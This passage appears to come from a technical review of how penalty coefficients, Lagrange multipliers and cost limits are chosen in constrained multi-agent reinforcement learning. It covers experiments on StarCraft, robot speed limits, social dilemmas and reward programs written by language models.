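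Alatur and colleagues avoid multipliers for the joint problem. The agents start from a joint policy that respects the limits. Each agent then finds its best change while the others stay fixed, which is a single-agent problem with no duality gap. The team adopts only the change that most benefits the agent making it. This keeps the team within its limits and leads to a generalised Nash equilibrium, but not necessarily a good one. In the original matching game, two agents that each choose 0 half the time earn 1, and neither can do better by changing alone. The method would stop there, even though independent agents can earn 5/4.

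A duality gap also limits what agents can achieve by agreeing on a multiplier. Kahe and Kebriaei, whose agents average their multipliers over a network, accept that the gap may be positive. Their analysis adds the error from using neural networks and shows that the error in the joint policy is at most the sum of the agents' separate errors.

### Multipliers that keep changing after training

The cycle in the matching game is a failure only if training must end with one fixed policy. If the agents kept alternating while in use, they would take turns and meet both requirements over time.

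In *Cooperative Multi-Agent Assignment over Stochastic Graphs via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Agorio, Van Alen and colleagues, 2025), robots have to patrol more regions than there are robots, and each region must have a robot in it for a required share of the time. Fixed multipliers are not enough even for one robot and two regions. If one region has a higher multiplier, the robot goes only there. If the multipliers are equal, visiting both regions scores the same as staying in one. The best multipliers therefore give an acceptable patrol the same score as an unacceptable one, even though there is no duality gap. *Multi-agent assignment via state augmented reinforcement learning* (2024) makes the same case against fixed weights.

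The solution, called *state augmentation*, treats the multipliers as part of what each agent observes:

1. During training, each robot learns a policy that takes its own position and the current multipliers as inputs, so that it can respond to many different multipliers.
2. During use, the policies stay fixed but the multipliers keep changing. A region's multiplier rises while the region gets too little coverage and falls while it gets more than it needs, which sends the robots to neglected regions.

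Each robot still acts independently given the multipliers. The robots coordinate because the multipliers are a shared record of which regions need attention.

This requires the robots to have similar copies of the multipliers. Each robot sees only its own position, so neighbours pass on one-bit messages about which regions are occupied. The links work only intermittently, and the whole network may never be connected at once. To stop errors from accumulating, each update also shrinks the old multiplier slightly. Agorio and colleagues prove that, with probability one, the robots meet their coverage requirements to within a margin the designer can make arbitrarily small. In simulations, five robots patrolled six regions and met the requirements in every run. The robots had no other reward to maximise, so the experiment does not show how much return a team would lose by using this method.

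Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson (2026), in *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus*, apply the method to much larger groups by restricting the problem. An agent's actions affect only its own state, and the total reward and total cost are sums over agents. Buildings that share a limit on electricity use fit this description. With N agents and a total limit *c*, the Lagrangian splits into a separate part for each agent:

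own reward + λ · (c/N − own cost)

This case has no duality gap, even though the agents randomise independently. Each agent's achievable pairs of reward and cost form a convex set, and the sum of convex sets is convex. The matching game lacks this structure because its reward depends on the combination of the agents' choices.

The buildings still need a common λ, which they reach by averaging their copies with their neighbours', as Kahe and Kebriaei's agents do. In simulations without this averaging, the buildings stayed under the limit only by postponing their demand for electricity indefinitely. With averaging, the same trained policies met both the demand and the limit, at a cost within 0.2% of a central controller's. The method handled up to 1,000 agents.

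In both of these methods the limits apply to long-run averages, which suits patrols and some limits on electricity use but not collisions.

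## What a coefficient does when it is too low, too high or applied too early

A poor coefficient can ruin training even when a good one exists. In *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, Shmueli and Shperberg (2026) trained the same team with several fixed coefficients and several kinds of multiplier, leaving the rest of the method unchanged.

### Eight soldiers against eight

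In the strategy game StarCraft, a team of eight agents fights eight soldiers controlled by the game's script. Each agent controls one soldier and sees only what is nearby. The agents share one reward, and each soldier they lose adds 1 to the team's cost. If a battle ends with enemies still alive, the team's surviving soldiers normally count as lost too, so a battle the team fails to win has a cost of 8. The cost limit is zero.

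The agents do most of their learning in a *world model*, a neural network trained on real battles to predict what happens next, including rewards and costs. They practise on imagined sequences in which the model predicts 14 steps of reward and cost. For each imagined action, the algorithm estimates two *advantages*: how much more reward the action led to than expected, and how much more cost. It standardises each kind across the batch, subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, and trains the policy on

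standardised reward advantage − λ × standardised cost advantage

At λ = 1, one standard deviation of cost cancels one standard deviation of reward. An action that is 2 standard deviations above average on reward and 1.5 above average on cost scores 0.5 at λ = 1 and −5.5 at λ = 5. Multiplying every reward by ten does not change these scores, because the standard deviation also grows tenfold.

But standardising also means that λ no longer sets a fixed rate between points of reward and lost soldiers. As a team learns to avoid losses, its actions differ less in cost, and standardising magnifies the differences that remain. The same λ then penalises each lost soldier more heavily.

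The table gives averages over three runs for each setting, after about 100,000 steps of real play:

| How the coefficient was set | Final coefficient | Cost per battle | Battles won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0 | 0 | 5.28 | 63% |
| Fixed at 1 | 1 | 1.75 | 97% |
| Fixed at 5 | 5 | 8.00 | 0% |
| Multiplier following measured cost | 0.54 | 2.05 | 95% |
| Multiplier following predicted cost | 0.22 | 2.49 | 95% |
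| PID control on measured cost | 8.28 | 8.00 | 0% |

No setting met the limit of zero, but equal weight cut the cost by two-thirds and won more battles. A team that ignores cost loses 37% of its battles, and these defeats account for about 3 of its 5.28 units of cost. It also loses about 3.7 soldiers in each victory. With equal weight, defeats are rare and a victory costs about 1.6 soldiers. Roughly half of the reduction therefore comes from winning more often, and the rest from losing fewer soldiers in each victory. Because a soldier that stays alive can keep fighting, cost and reward mostly favour the same behaviour, so this game provides little evidence of how much reward a team must give up for safety.

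The learned multiplier was too low for most of training. It started near zero and rose by 0.00004 for each lost soldier, so it would have needed 25,000 losses to reach 1. Raising the limit to 4 slowed it further, because only losses above four then increased it. The team trained with that limit lost 5.03 soldiers per battle and won 69% of its battles, little better than the team that ignored cost. Equal weight would have met the limit easily.

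### Avoiding the battle and paying for it

With a coefficient of 5, the agents learned to stay away from the enemies. Time ran out with all of them alive, and the team incurred the full cost of 8 that the coefficient was supposed to reduce.

At λ = 5, reward has little influence on learning. If the reward and cost advantages are uncorrelated, cost accounts for 25/26 of the variance in the training signal. Keeping away from the enemy is the surest way to avoid losses over the next few steps, while the penalty for running out of time comes only at the end.

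The agents' cost estimates probably reflected little of that charge. A second network, the *critic*, estimates the cost that lies beyond the imagined steps. In other runs with the coefficient fixed at 5, its average estimate of the remaining cost was 0.13. A charge of 8 a hundred steps ahead, discounted by a factor of 0.99 per step, would still count as 2.9. A critic that predicted this charge might have made fighting seem better even at λ = 5, so the collapse does not show that 5 is a general upper limit.

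PID control, which sets the coefficient partly in proportion to the current excess cost, failed in the same way. Shmueli and Shperberg had chosen its settings for a different task. Early battles had a cost of 8, which pushed the coefficient above 8 within 600 steps, or roughly 20 battles. The agents then stopped fighting, so the cost stayed at 8 and kept the coefficient high.

Shmueli and Shperberg attribute these failures to applying a high coefficient before the model had learned the task. Their experiments do not separate the effect of the coefficient's size from that of its timing, because no run introduced a coefficient of 5 after the team had learned to win. Giving the cost term equal weight from the first step did no harm, so applying it early is not enough to cause the collapse.

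### A robot with a speed limit

Cost and reward conflict more directly in the second test. Two agents control three joints each of a simulated two-legged robot, which earns reward for running and incurs cost while it exceeds a speed limit. Shmueli and Shperberg set a tight limit of 5 and a loose one of 25 on the cost of an episode. Each entry averages three runs:

| | Tight limit: reward | Tight limit: cost | Loose limit: reward | Loose limit: cost |
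|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0 | 2,683 | 474 | 2,550 | 400 |
| Fixed at 1, first set | 1,954 | 0.6 | 2,282 | 2.7 |
| Fixed at 1, second set | 1,985 | 2.4 | 1,905 | 1.2 |
| Multiplier starting near 0 | 1,974 | 18.2 | 2,527 | 16.6 |
| Multiplier starting at 1 | 2,266 | 4.0 | 2,605 | 19.1 |
| Multiplier following predicted cost | 1,971 | 29.1 | 1,913 | 87.0 |

Under the tight limit, runs with a multiplier that started near zero ended at 3.6 times the allowed cost, while equal weighting met the limit with about the same reward. Under the loose limit, the multiplier already kept the cost within bounds, and equal weighting reduced the reward by 10% in one set of runs and 25% in the other.

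A fixed coefficient does not depend on the limit, so the four equal-weight results are repeats of a single setting. They average a reward of about 2,030 and a cost of 1.7, and judging by their spread, all 12 runs ended with a cost below 5. This reward is 20% lower than with the multiplier at the loose limit. The fixed coefficient kept the robot slow even when the limit allowed far more speeding.

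These experiments used one task per benchmark and three runs per setting, so they support the large differences better than the small ones. Ignoring cost put the robot far over both limits, and giving cost and reward equal weight kept it well under them. The ranking of the multipliers is much less certain. Starting the multiplier at 1 gave the highest average reward of any method that penalized cost, but one of the three runs on each benchmark exceeded the limit.

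### Charges that arrive before the skill

A multiplier can also become too large if it rises quickly. When Shmueli and Shperberg made its steps ten times larger, the robot met the tight limit with a cost of 4.6 but earned a quarter less reward. At the loose limit, cost fell from 16.6 to zero and reward fell by 55%, although the robot had already been within the limit.

Similar problems occur in single-agent learning. The documentation for OmniSafe, a safe-learning software library, warns in *Lagrangian Methods* that a high starting multiplier or a large step may lead to low reward, and that small values may lead to violations. *CSPO* (2026) tested starting values for a standard multiplier method and found that high ones often made the agent overly cautious, while low ones could lead to long periods of violation or costs that swung up and down.

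Two penalties in the same task may need to differ in severity. In *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), several drones learn to catch another in a net. A drone that touches the target with its body receives a mild penalty and keeps flying, so that it can gradually learn to avoid such contact while still trying to make a catch. When collisions between pursuers were also penalized mildly, the pursuers learned to spread out more slowly, so the designers imposed a heavy penalty for these collisions and ended the episode after one. Contact with the target may have needed the milder penalty because a pursuer has to come close to its target but not to its teammates.

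### Measured cost and predicted cost

An algorithm that trains in a world model can adjust its multiplier using either the cost the model predicts or the cost measured in real episodes. Suppose the limit is 3 and the model predicts only two-thirds of the real cost. If the algorithm uses the predicted cost, the multiplier stops rising when that cost is 3, even though the real cost is 4.5. With the measured cost, the multiplier can settle only when the real cost is within the limit.

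An error of this size is realistic. Shmueli and Shperberg's model underestimated the cost in 17 of the 18 runs they checked. With the learned multiplier, it underestimated the cost by 33% in the StarCraft battle and by 35% for the robot at the loose limit.

They also prove where such a gap comes from. For a fixed policy, the real cost minus the predicted cost over the imagined steps is

Σₜ γᵗ (error in the cost of step *t* + γ × error from predicting the next state)

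The second error matters only through its effect on future cost. In the StarCraft runs, the first error was under 1% of the real cost. The second was positive in every run, so the model estimated the cost of each step almost correctly but predicted that the rest of the battle would go better than it did.

A designer might try to correct for this by lowering the limit on predicted cost by a safety margin. The theorem gives a margin that is guaranteed to be large enough, but calculating it requires a bound on the model's average error in next-state probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1. If that bound is above 0.16, the margin exceeds the largest gap any model could have. The best bound the training data supported was roughly 0.7 for each agent, so the guarantee was of no use.

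Updating λ from measured cost removes the need for a margin. A uniform error in the size of predicted costs does not affect the policy update, because standardising removes it. The model can still mislead the agent by wrongly predicting which actions are costly. Suppose a safe action has no reward or cost, and an unsafe one has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, but the model predicts no cost for either. The agent then chooses the unsafe action at every λ, so the measured cost keeps raising λ indefinitely without changing the agent's behaviour.

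In the StarCraft battle, the multiplier that followed predicted cost reached 0.22 instead of 0.54, but three runs each are too few to tell whether the resulting costs, 2.49 and 2.05, really differ. Underprediction only partly explains the lower multiplier. Imagined sequences start partway through a battle and discount later losses, so they contain less cost than a whole battle even when the model is accurate.

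Earlier single-agent work faced the same choice between real and predicted costs. *SafeDreamer* (2023) uses real episode costs when it plans during play, but predicted costs when it trains a policy in imagination. *Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (2022) reports that large errors in predicted cost kept agents from learning safe policies, so its method switched to the real cost of each training episode.

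In a social dilemma, a penalty based on poor estimates can eliminate cooperation. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* tested an inequality penalty in Cleanup with agents that see only part of the map and have to estimate how well off they and others are. Agents without memory earned nothing because they reacted to inequalities that did not exist. Agents with memory reached only about 400 apples, while a different social preference produced 1,725 under the same conditions.

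### Thresholds in social dilemmas

Experiments that vary a coefficient in social dilemmas often find a threshold. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LMFPPO-UBP*, placed 40,000 learning agents on a grid. Each agent plays five overlapping public goods games with its neighbours. A contribution of 1 is multiplied by *r* and split among the five players of a game, so an agent that contributes in all five games loses 5 − r. The environment charges a defector *p* for each of its four neighbours that cooperates. With *n* cooperating neighbours, contributing is therefore better when

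p · n > 5 − r

The smallest *r* at which cooperation appeared fell from 5.0 without a charge to 4.5 at p = 0.3 and 4.1 at p = 0.7. At p = 0.9, full cooperation appeared at r = 3.6. By the formula, these values correspond to agents with between one and two cooperating neighbours, slightly fewer than the two expected if everyone chose at random.

The change is abrupt because, under this formula, each new cooperator raises the charge on any neighbour that defects, which makes further cooperation more likely. When every agent defects, the charge is zero, so universal defection remains stable for any *r* below 5. Like the inequality charge, this charge can turn a Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt, and the result then depends on how many agents cooperate early on.

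With a punishment coefficient of p = 1.1, the population cooperated fully at r = 3.0, defected completely at r = 3.1 and cooperated again at higher values of r. Yang and colleagues conclude that excessive punishment distorts the payoffs, and chose p = 0.5 as a compromise. Chance is at least as plausible an explanation, because a larger p never makes defection more attractive and outcomes close to a threshold vary between runs. In 50 repeats at p = 0.5, the 95% confidence interval for average cooperation was 12–36% at r = 4.1 and 87–100% at r = 4.3.

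*Emergence of cooperation under punishment* (2024) found a similar jump among reinforcement learners that punish one another. When punishing greatly reduced the punisher's own reward, increasing the strength of punishment had almost no effect until it reached a range where the population could end up with either high cooperation or near-total defection, depending on its initial state. Above that range, cooperation was high regardless of the initial state.

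Some coefficients in social dilemmas work best at an intermediate value, as Xu and colleagues found for altruism in Cleanup. LIO is also sensitive to its payment coefficient.

### Smooth trade-offs and plateaus in safety tasks

Single agents under safety limits usually respond more gradually to changes in the coefficient. In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) tested 25 fixed coefficients from 0.1 to 10 on eight simulated robot tasks, with ten runs of each. They scaled the gradients so that a coefficient of 1 gave reward and cost equal weight. As the coefficient rose, average cost fell on every task, and return also fell, with small exceptions on two tasks. Even at 10, cost did not jump to its maximum as it did in StarCraft, presumably because a robot that barely moves incurs little cost, whereas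 soldiers that don't fight incur the maximum.

The right coefficient can be hard to find even when the curve is smooth. For a one-legged hopping robot, return rose steeply as the allowed cost increased to about 25, slowly up to about 300, and steeply again after that. The best coefficient therefore depended on the limit as well as the task. Spoor and colleagues read off the coefficient at which average cost should equal a given limit, then trained new agents with it. The new agents' average cost exceeded the limit in 7 of 16 cases. In another case, it was only 4.75 when the limit was 25. Runs with the same coefficient varied widely, and smoothing the curves added error.

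Some penalties work equally well at any sufficiently high value. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) found that costs might not settle when the penalty factor in its method was too small, but that all sufficiently large values gave almost identical learning curves. A penalty can behave this way when it is charged only on cost above a limit. In the warehouse example, where *c* collisions per shift allow a return of 12c − c², charging κ for each collision beyond the second leads to two collisions at any κ of 8 or more. Charging for every collision instead leads to two at a coefficient of 8, one at 10 and none at 12.

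There may also be no acceptable value among those tested. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested eight coefficients from 0.3 to 1,000, looking for the one with the fewest violations among those that did not clearly reduce return. In a task where a simulated car drives to a goal, none qualified, so the experimenters used 0.3 because its return came closest to qualifying.

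A coefficient can also be too high for reasons unrelated to the trade-off between goals. In *Fully Decentralized and Safety-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Control on Networks* (2026), each agent's reward is a weighted sum of three terms, one of which penalizes collisions. The designers set all three weights to 0.05 because higher values made training unstable. Raising all three equally doesn't change the balance between avoiding collisions and the other goals, so the instability came from the overall size of the learning signal.

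## Ways of choosing and adapting the coefficient

A designer can calculate a coefficient, search for one, or let the training process adjust it. Calculation is cheapest, but it requires the payoffs.

### Calculating an incentive from the payoffs

In a small game with known payoffs, the flat charge for defecting has to exceed both greed and fear. A similar calculation works for rewards that agents send each other. *Emergent cooperation from mutual acknowledgment exchange in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Phan, Sommer and colleagues, 2024) describes a method called MATE, in which agents exchange tokens as acknowledgments. A token adds a fixed amount *x* to the recipient's reward. An agent that is doing at least as well as it expected sends a token to each neighbour. The neighbour replies with *x* if the token leaves it at least as well off as it expected, and with −*x* otherwise.

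Altmann and colleagues work out what this does to the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two cooperators each end up with R + 2x. A lone defector ends up with T − x, because the cooperator rejects its token, and the cooperator gets S + x. Two defectors still get P. Cooperating is then at least as good as defecting, whatever the partner does, if

x ≥ max(P − S, (T − R)/3)

Greed has a weight of only one third because an agent that defects against a cooperator forgoes 2*x* and loses another *x*. With the payoffs used earlier (T = 4, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0), the token must be worth at least 1.

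The formula sets no upper limit on *x*, but the penalty works only if the exploited agent rejects the defector's token. If *x* is too large, the token could more than make up for being exploited, and the agent would accept it and reward the defector.

### Exchanging reward differences

Altmann and colleagues' own method, DRIVE, has no fixed token. Agents calculate the size of each incentive from their rewards:

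1. An agent that is doing at least as well as it expected sends its latest reward to its neighbours.
2. Each neighbour subtracts this number from its own average reward in the current training epoch and sends back the difference.
3. The first agent adds the difference to its reward, and the neighbour subtracts it from its own. An agent with several neighbours uses only the lowest difference.

Suppose one agent has defected against a cooperator throughout the epoch. It sends its reward of 4. The cooperator's average is 0, so it replies with −4. The defector's reward falls to 0 and the cooperator's rises to 4, which swaps T and S:

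| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, without DRIVE | 3 | 0 |
| Defect, without DRIVE | 4 | 1 |
| Cooperate, with DRIVE | 3 | 4 |
| Defect, with DRIVE | 0 | 1 |

Cooperation is now dominant. If every payoff grows tenfold, so does the difference the agents exchange, and nobody has to retune anything.

The full swap happens only under sustained exploitation. If two agents cooperate for nine rounds and one defects in the tenth, the victim's average is still 2.7. The defector sends 4, receives −1.3 and keeps 2.7, slightly less than the 3 it would have earned by cooperating. Altmann and colleagues chose the average so that one lucky or unlucky round would not trigger a large transfer.

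They prove that cooperation is the better choice under the swapped payoffs, but they state that this does not guarantee that learning agents will converge on cooperation.

The experiments covered a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a coin-collecting game with two or four agents, and Harvest with twelve. Each method had 20 runs of 4,000 epochs. With constant rewards, DRIVE and MATE did about equally well in the larger games. Altmann and colleagues then changed the rewards during training in four ways:

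| Change | Effect on rewards | Result for DRIVE |
|---|---|---|
| Linear increase | From 1 to 5 times the original | Little affected |
| Exponential decay | Down to about 2% of the original | Little affected |
| Steps | From 10 to 13 times the original | Little affected |
| Shrinking waves | Repeatedly close to zero | Brief dips, then recovery |

MATE, with a token of 1, maintained cooperation only under the linear increase in Harvest and cooperated much less than before in every other case. The token condition explains the failures when rewards grew, since a tenfold increase raises the required token to 10. It doesn't explain the failures under exponential decay, where a token of 1 ended up more than 50 times the required size. Exploited agents may have accepted the tokens because they were so large, as described above.

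The comparison with inequity aversion is less informative because Altmann and colleagues reused the β of 0.05 that Hughes and colleagues had found for Cleanup and Harvest. That value is well below the threshold of 1/3 derived earlier for the payoffs in this Prisoner's Dilemma, so these agents had little reason to cooperate even before the rewards changed.

### Searching over values

In larger games, designers usually search for a coefficient by training with many values. *Promoting Coordination through Policy Regularization in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) introduces two methods that needed such a search. TeamReg penalises errors in predicting teammates' actions. One coefficient sets how strongly an agent learns to predict its teammates, and another sets how strongly it learns to be predictable to them. CoachReg adds a "coach" during training, which receives every agent's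 observations and chooses one of four sub-policies for the whole team. Its coefficients set how strongly agents learn to match the coach's choice, how strongly they learn to act well under that choice, and how far the coach adapts to them.

For each method and task, the researchers drew 50 random combinations of settings and trained each one three times for 15,000 episodes of 100 steps. That is 225 million steps of play. They searched from 0.001 to 1 for the first two coefficients and from 0.1 to 10 for the coach's. The best combinations used these values:

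| | Spread | Bounce | Chase | Compromise | Football |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeamReg: predict teammates | 0.054 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.0013 | 0.1 |
| TeamReg: be predictable | 0.29 | 0.0026 | 0.0026 | 0.56 | 0.02 |
| CoachReg: agree with the coach | 0.13 | 0.0066 | 0.0069 | 0.65 | 0.027 |
| CoachReg: act well under its choice | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.86 | 0.5 | 0.027 |
| CoachReg: coach adapts to agents | 8.4 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 1.3 | 2.4 |

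The best weight on predictability varied about 200-fold between tasks. Some of this variation is probably due to chance, because the search changed six or seven settings at once, including learning rates. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a thesis that includes this work, reports that the methods improved performance on many cooperative problems.

The Compromise task shows how a search can lead to a poor choice of weight. A spring joins two agents that each earn reward at their own landmark. TeamReg did worse than every other method on this task, and high weights on predictability sometimes let one agent drag the other around. The dragging earned high reward until the dragged agent learned to pull back, about halfway through the final 30,000-episode runs. The search runs were only half as long, and the researchers scored each run by its best snapshot,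 so they may have selected a high weight for its early success.

Mapping the effect of one coefficient also takes many runs. Spoor and colleagues' single-agent study used 2,480 runs and about 57,000 processor-core hours. For each task, their sweep of 25 coefficient values took 250 runs, or roughly 5,700 core hours.

A designer who needs only one coefficient can find it by repeatedly halving the range that contains it. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) gives an example where the goal was to keep half of a neural network's connections. Two runs set the ends of the range and five more narrowed it. This method works when a higher coefficient reliably lowers the cost, but noisy runs can lead the designer to keep the wrong half of the range.

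A search can also set a multiplier's range. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* capped the multiplier at the largest tested coefficient up to which the average return stayed above 75% of its value without a penalty. The cap was 1 in one environment, 10 in two and 30 in two others, and it was also used as the multiplier's step size.

### Raising the coefficient gradually

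A warm-up schedule starts the coefficient at or near zero and raises it to its final value over a set number of training rounds. This is meant to let agents learn the task before the cost term discourages them from trying. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) notes that a multiplier that starts too high can slow learning.

The warehouse robots from earlier would exceed their collision limit during a warm-up. They have *c* = 6 − α/2 collisions per shift at coefficient α and a limit of 2, so the right coefficient is 8. If α rises steadily from 0 to 8 over 50 shifts, the robots average about four collisions per shift and exceed their limit by about 100 collisions in total. That many extra collisions may be acceptable in a simulator but not in a real warehouse.

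A schedule changes when the full coefficient applies, but the designer still has to choose the coefficient's final value and guess how long the agents need to learn the task. A multiplier that starts at zero also provides a warm-up, but it rises at a rate that depends on how far the agents exceed their limit.

### A multiplier and its step size

A learned multiplier needs a limit, a measurement of cost and a step size. Zheng and colleagues measure the excess relative to the limit:

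λ ← λ + η · (cost − d)/d, kept between 0 and λ_max

With a limit of 2, a cost of 3 counts as an excess of 0.5, and so does a cost of 300 with a limit of 200. The formula doesn't work for a limit of zero, and a very small limit produces very large steps.

Zheng and colleagues call the cap λ_max a practical choice. If the cap is below the multiplier needed to keep the team within its limit, the team will stay over it. With a cap of 5, the warehouse robots would settle at 3.5 collisions rather than 2.

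### PID control

The ordinary multiplier adds up past violations, so it keeps rising until the cost comes down to the limit. The multiplier is then at its highest, so it pushes the cost below the limit. While the cost is there, the multiplier falls, and the cost can climb past the limit again. The resulting oscillation resembles that of the frictionless spring in the equations for LIO.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, reduced these swings with a standard technique from control engineering. PID stands for proportional, integral and derivative:

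λ = max(0, K_P · excess + K_I · accumulated excess + K_D · latest rise in cost)

- The proportional term responds to the current excess, so it changes as soon as the cost does and damps the oscillation.
- The integral term is the ordinary multiplier. It is still necessary, because it is the only term that can hold λ above zero once the cost has settled at its limit.
- The derivative term responds when the cost rises, even if it is still below the limit. It ignores falls in cost.

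Suppose the limit is 2, the cost has just risen from 3 to 4, and the accumulated excess is now 7. With K_P = 1, K_I = 0.5 and K_D = 1, the multiplier is 2 + 3.5 + 1 = 6.5. If the cost then falls to 2, the proportional and derivative terms become zero and the multiplier drops to 3.5. With the integral term alone, the multiplier would have been 3.5 both times.

In tests with a simulated four-legged robot, increasing K_I made the ordinary multiplier oscillate less but also lowered the return. At K_I = 0.1, the multiplier jumped between extremes. Adding the proportional term kept costs steady and returns fairly high for K_I between roughly 0.0001 and 0.1. In another task, the derivative term removed an early overshoot in cost.

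Later comparisons have been less favourable to PID. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between PID and an ordinary multiplier, even after substantial tuning. Spoor and colleagues found that neither was consistently better and that the ranking depended on the cost limit. PID also has three gains to set instead of one step size. The PID run that failed in StarCraft used gains chosen for a different task. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) criticises both kinds of multiplier for needing new settings in each environment and proposes another control rule to avoid this.

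### When rewards or costs change scale

As the warehouse example showed, a limit still means the same thing when every reward grows tenfold, but the multiplier takes much longer to become large enough to enforce it unless the step size grows too.

Changing the unit of cost has a larger effect. If each collision counts as 10 instead of 1, the multiplier should end up ten times smaller, but each violation pushes it up ten times as much. The step size must therefore be a hundred times smaller to give the same training run.

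Stooke and colleagues reduce the dependence on reward scale by rescaling the gradients. If the reward gradient has length 20 and the cost gradient has length 4, they multiply the cost gradient by 5, so a multiplier λ of 1 gives both gradients equal influence. If rewards grow tenfold, the factor becomes 50 and the balance stays the same. They also divide the combined gradient by 1 + λ, so a large multiplier does not cause large changes to the policy.

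The table shows how settings must change to produce the same behaviour:

| Setting | Rewards × 10 | Costs × 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed coefficient | × 10 | ÷ 10 |
| Cost limit | Same | × 10 |
| Step size, ordinary multiplier | × 10 | ÷ 100 |
| Step size, excess relative to the limit | × 10 | ÷ 10 |
| Step size, rescaled gradients | Same | ÷ 10 |
| Step size, both changes | Same | Same |

Stooke and colleagues tested their rescaling with rewards at 0.1, 1 and 10 times the usual size. The training runs differed greatly without the rescaling but were nearly identical with it.

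Rescaling the gradients also changes what the multiplier means. At the best policy for any binding limit, the reward and cost gradients point in the same direction, because a small change to the policy can raise the return only by raising the cost. Once rescaling gives them the same length, they cancel at a multiplier of 1, whatever the limit. This makes 1 a sensible starting value, but the multiplier no longer measures how much return a unit of cost is worth. The standardised advantages that Shmueli and Shperberg use have a similar drawback.

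### Reward programs written by language models

A language model can write the reward function as a program, which is then tested by training agents with it. Urgun and Gungor (2026), in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, used this approach in Overcooked, a game in which two agents cook and deliver soups. The team earns 20 points per soup and nothing for intermediate steps.

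The language model first wrote four programs that gave each agent extra rewards, for example for progress towards a delivery. Urgun and Gungor trained agents with each program and measured how many points they earned from soups alone. They also measured how evenly the extra rewards fell on the two agents and how closely the agents' actions depended on each other. The model used these results to write four more programs. The table gives the average points from soups in each kitchen:

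| Kitchen | No extra reward | Best of first four | Best of second four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 148 | 180 | 188 |
| Forced Coordination | 32 | 55 | 103 |
| Coordination Ring | 13 | 102 | 153 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 231 | 322 | 381 |

The gains are large, but they were measured against agents that got no extra reward, so they don't show that the programs beat rewards written by people. The reported variation is across test episodes rather than repeated training runs, so some of the gain may come from picking the best of several runs.

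People still set the coefficient, λ, which stayed fixed. Each agent maximised the soup reward plus λ times the program's reward. Judging programs by soups alone stops agents from profiting by collecting extra rewards without delivering anything. But if collisions also mattered, the designer would need a weight or a limit on collisions to choose the best program.

*GARDEN* (2026) avoids repeating this process for every task by having a language model develop one reward program for a family of related scenarios. The model examines the game's code, the training records and the agents' behaviour, and the resulting program works in new scenarios without changes. With the same number of candidate programs and trial runs, this approach did better than two simpler ways of giving the model feedback.

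*The End of Reward Engineering* (2026) argues that designers should describe what they want in ordinary language instead of writing reward functions by hand. Its example is "The robots should work together efficiently without collisions." This sentence is easier to write than a formula but does not specify how many deliveries the robots should give up to avoid one collision. The language model has to supply that number, and the designer may not notice what it is.

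### Limits or fixed coefficients

Ramirez and colleagues argue that designers should use limits for any non-negotiable requirement. A limit has the same units as the thing it restricts, such as collisions per shift, so people can discuss it without knowing how the training works. A coefficient of 0.3 doesn't specify a collision rate, and the rate it produces may change when the task or the network changes. Paternain and colleagues write that tuning these coefficients "can be as hard as solving the RL problem itself".

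Ramirez and colleagues also argue that constraints make it easier to hold developers accountable. If a company promises that a language model will give no unsafe answers, raising the permitted number to five obviously changes the promise. Lowering a penalty coefficient can have the same effect but look like routine tuning.

Their third argument is that there may be no fixed coefficient that gives the right result, as can happen with the duality gap between independent agents. In one example, every available choice has a loss *f* and a restricted quantity *g* with f² + g² = 1. If *g* may be at most 0.6, the lowest permitted loss is 0.8. Minimising f + c · g never finds this solution. If *c* is below 1, the minimum is at *g* = 1, which breaks the limit. If *c* is above 1, it is at *g* = 0, where the loss is 1. An ordinary multiplier also fails here, but one with a strong enough proportional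 term found the solution at every limit tested. The problem is less serious for a single reinforcement learner, which can choose at random between the two extremes.

One classification experiment compared 20 fixed coefficients with 20 step sizes for updating a multiplier, aiming for an average predicted probability of 70% for one class. Fifteen of the step sizes came within one percentage point of the target, but none of the coefficients did. The multiplier reached 84% accuracy at the target, compared with 74% for the closest coefficient that met the requirement. This result depends partly on how the coefficients were spaced. A coefficient of 1 gave an average of 54% and the next one tested gave at least 75%, so a few more runs between them would probably have found a suitable value. The five step sizes that missed the target were the smallest, and they raised the multiplier too slowly.

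One objection to using limits is that someone must still choose them. Spoor and colleagues note that researchers often choose a limit arbitrarily, although it can determine how much return an agent loses and which training method looks best. Ramirez and colleagues accept that a penalty may suit preferences and other quantities without a clear threshold. Most cost terms in social dilemmas are of this kind.

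Another reply is that the multiplier's step size is a new setting to tune, and damping adds more. Ramirez and colleagues answer that with a bad step size, training still aims at the right problem but solves it badly, whereas a bad coefficient makes it solve the wrong problem. In practice the difference can be small, because training has to stop at some point, and a team whose multiplier rose too slowly will still exceed its limit. With a limit, though, the designer can see the failure and knows which way to adjust the step size.

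Limits are therefore the better default when a requirement is numerical, such as a safety standard or an energy budget. A team that meets the limit in training may still exceed it in use, whether it was trained with a limit or a fixed coefficient.

### Agents with different owners

All these methods assume that somebody can decide how every agent learns. If the agents belong to different companies, each owner may prefer a coefficient of zero for its own agent.

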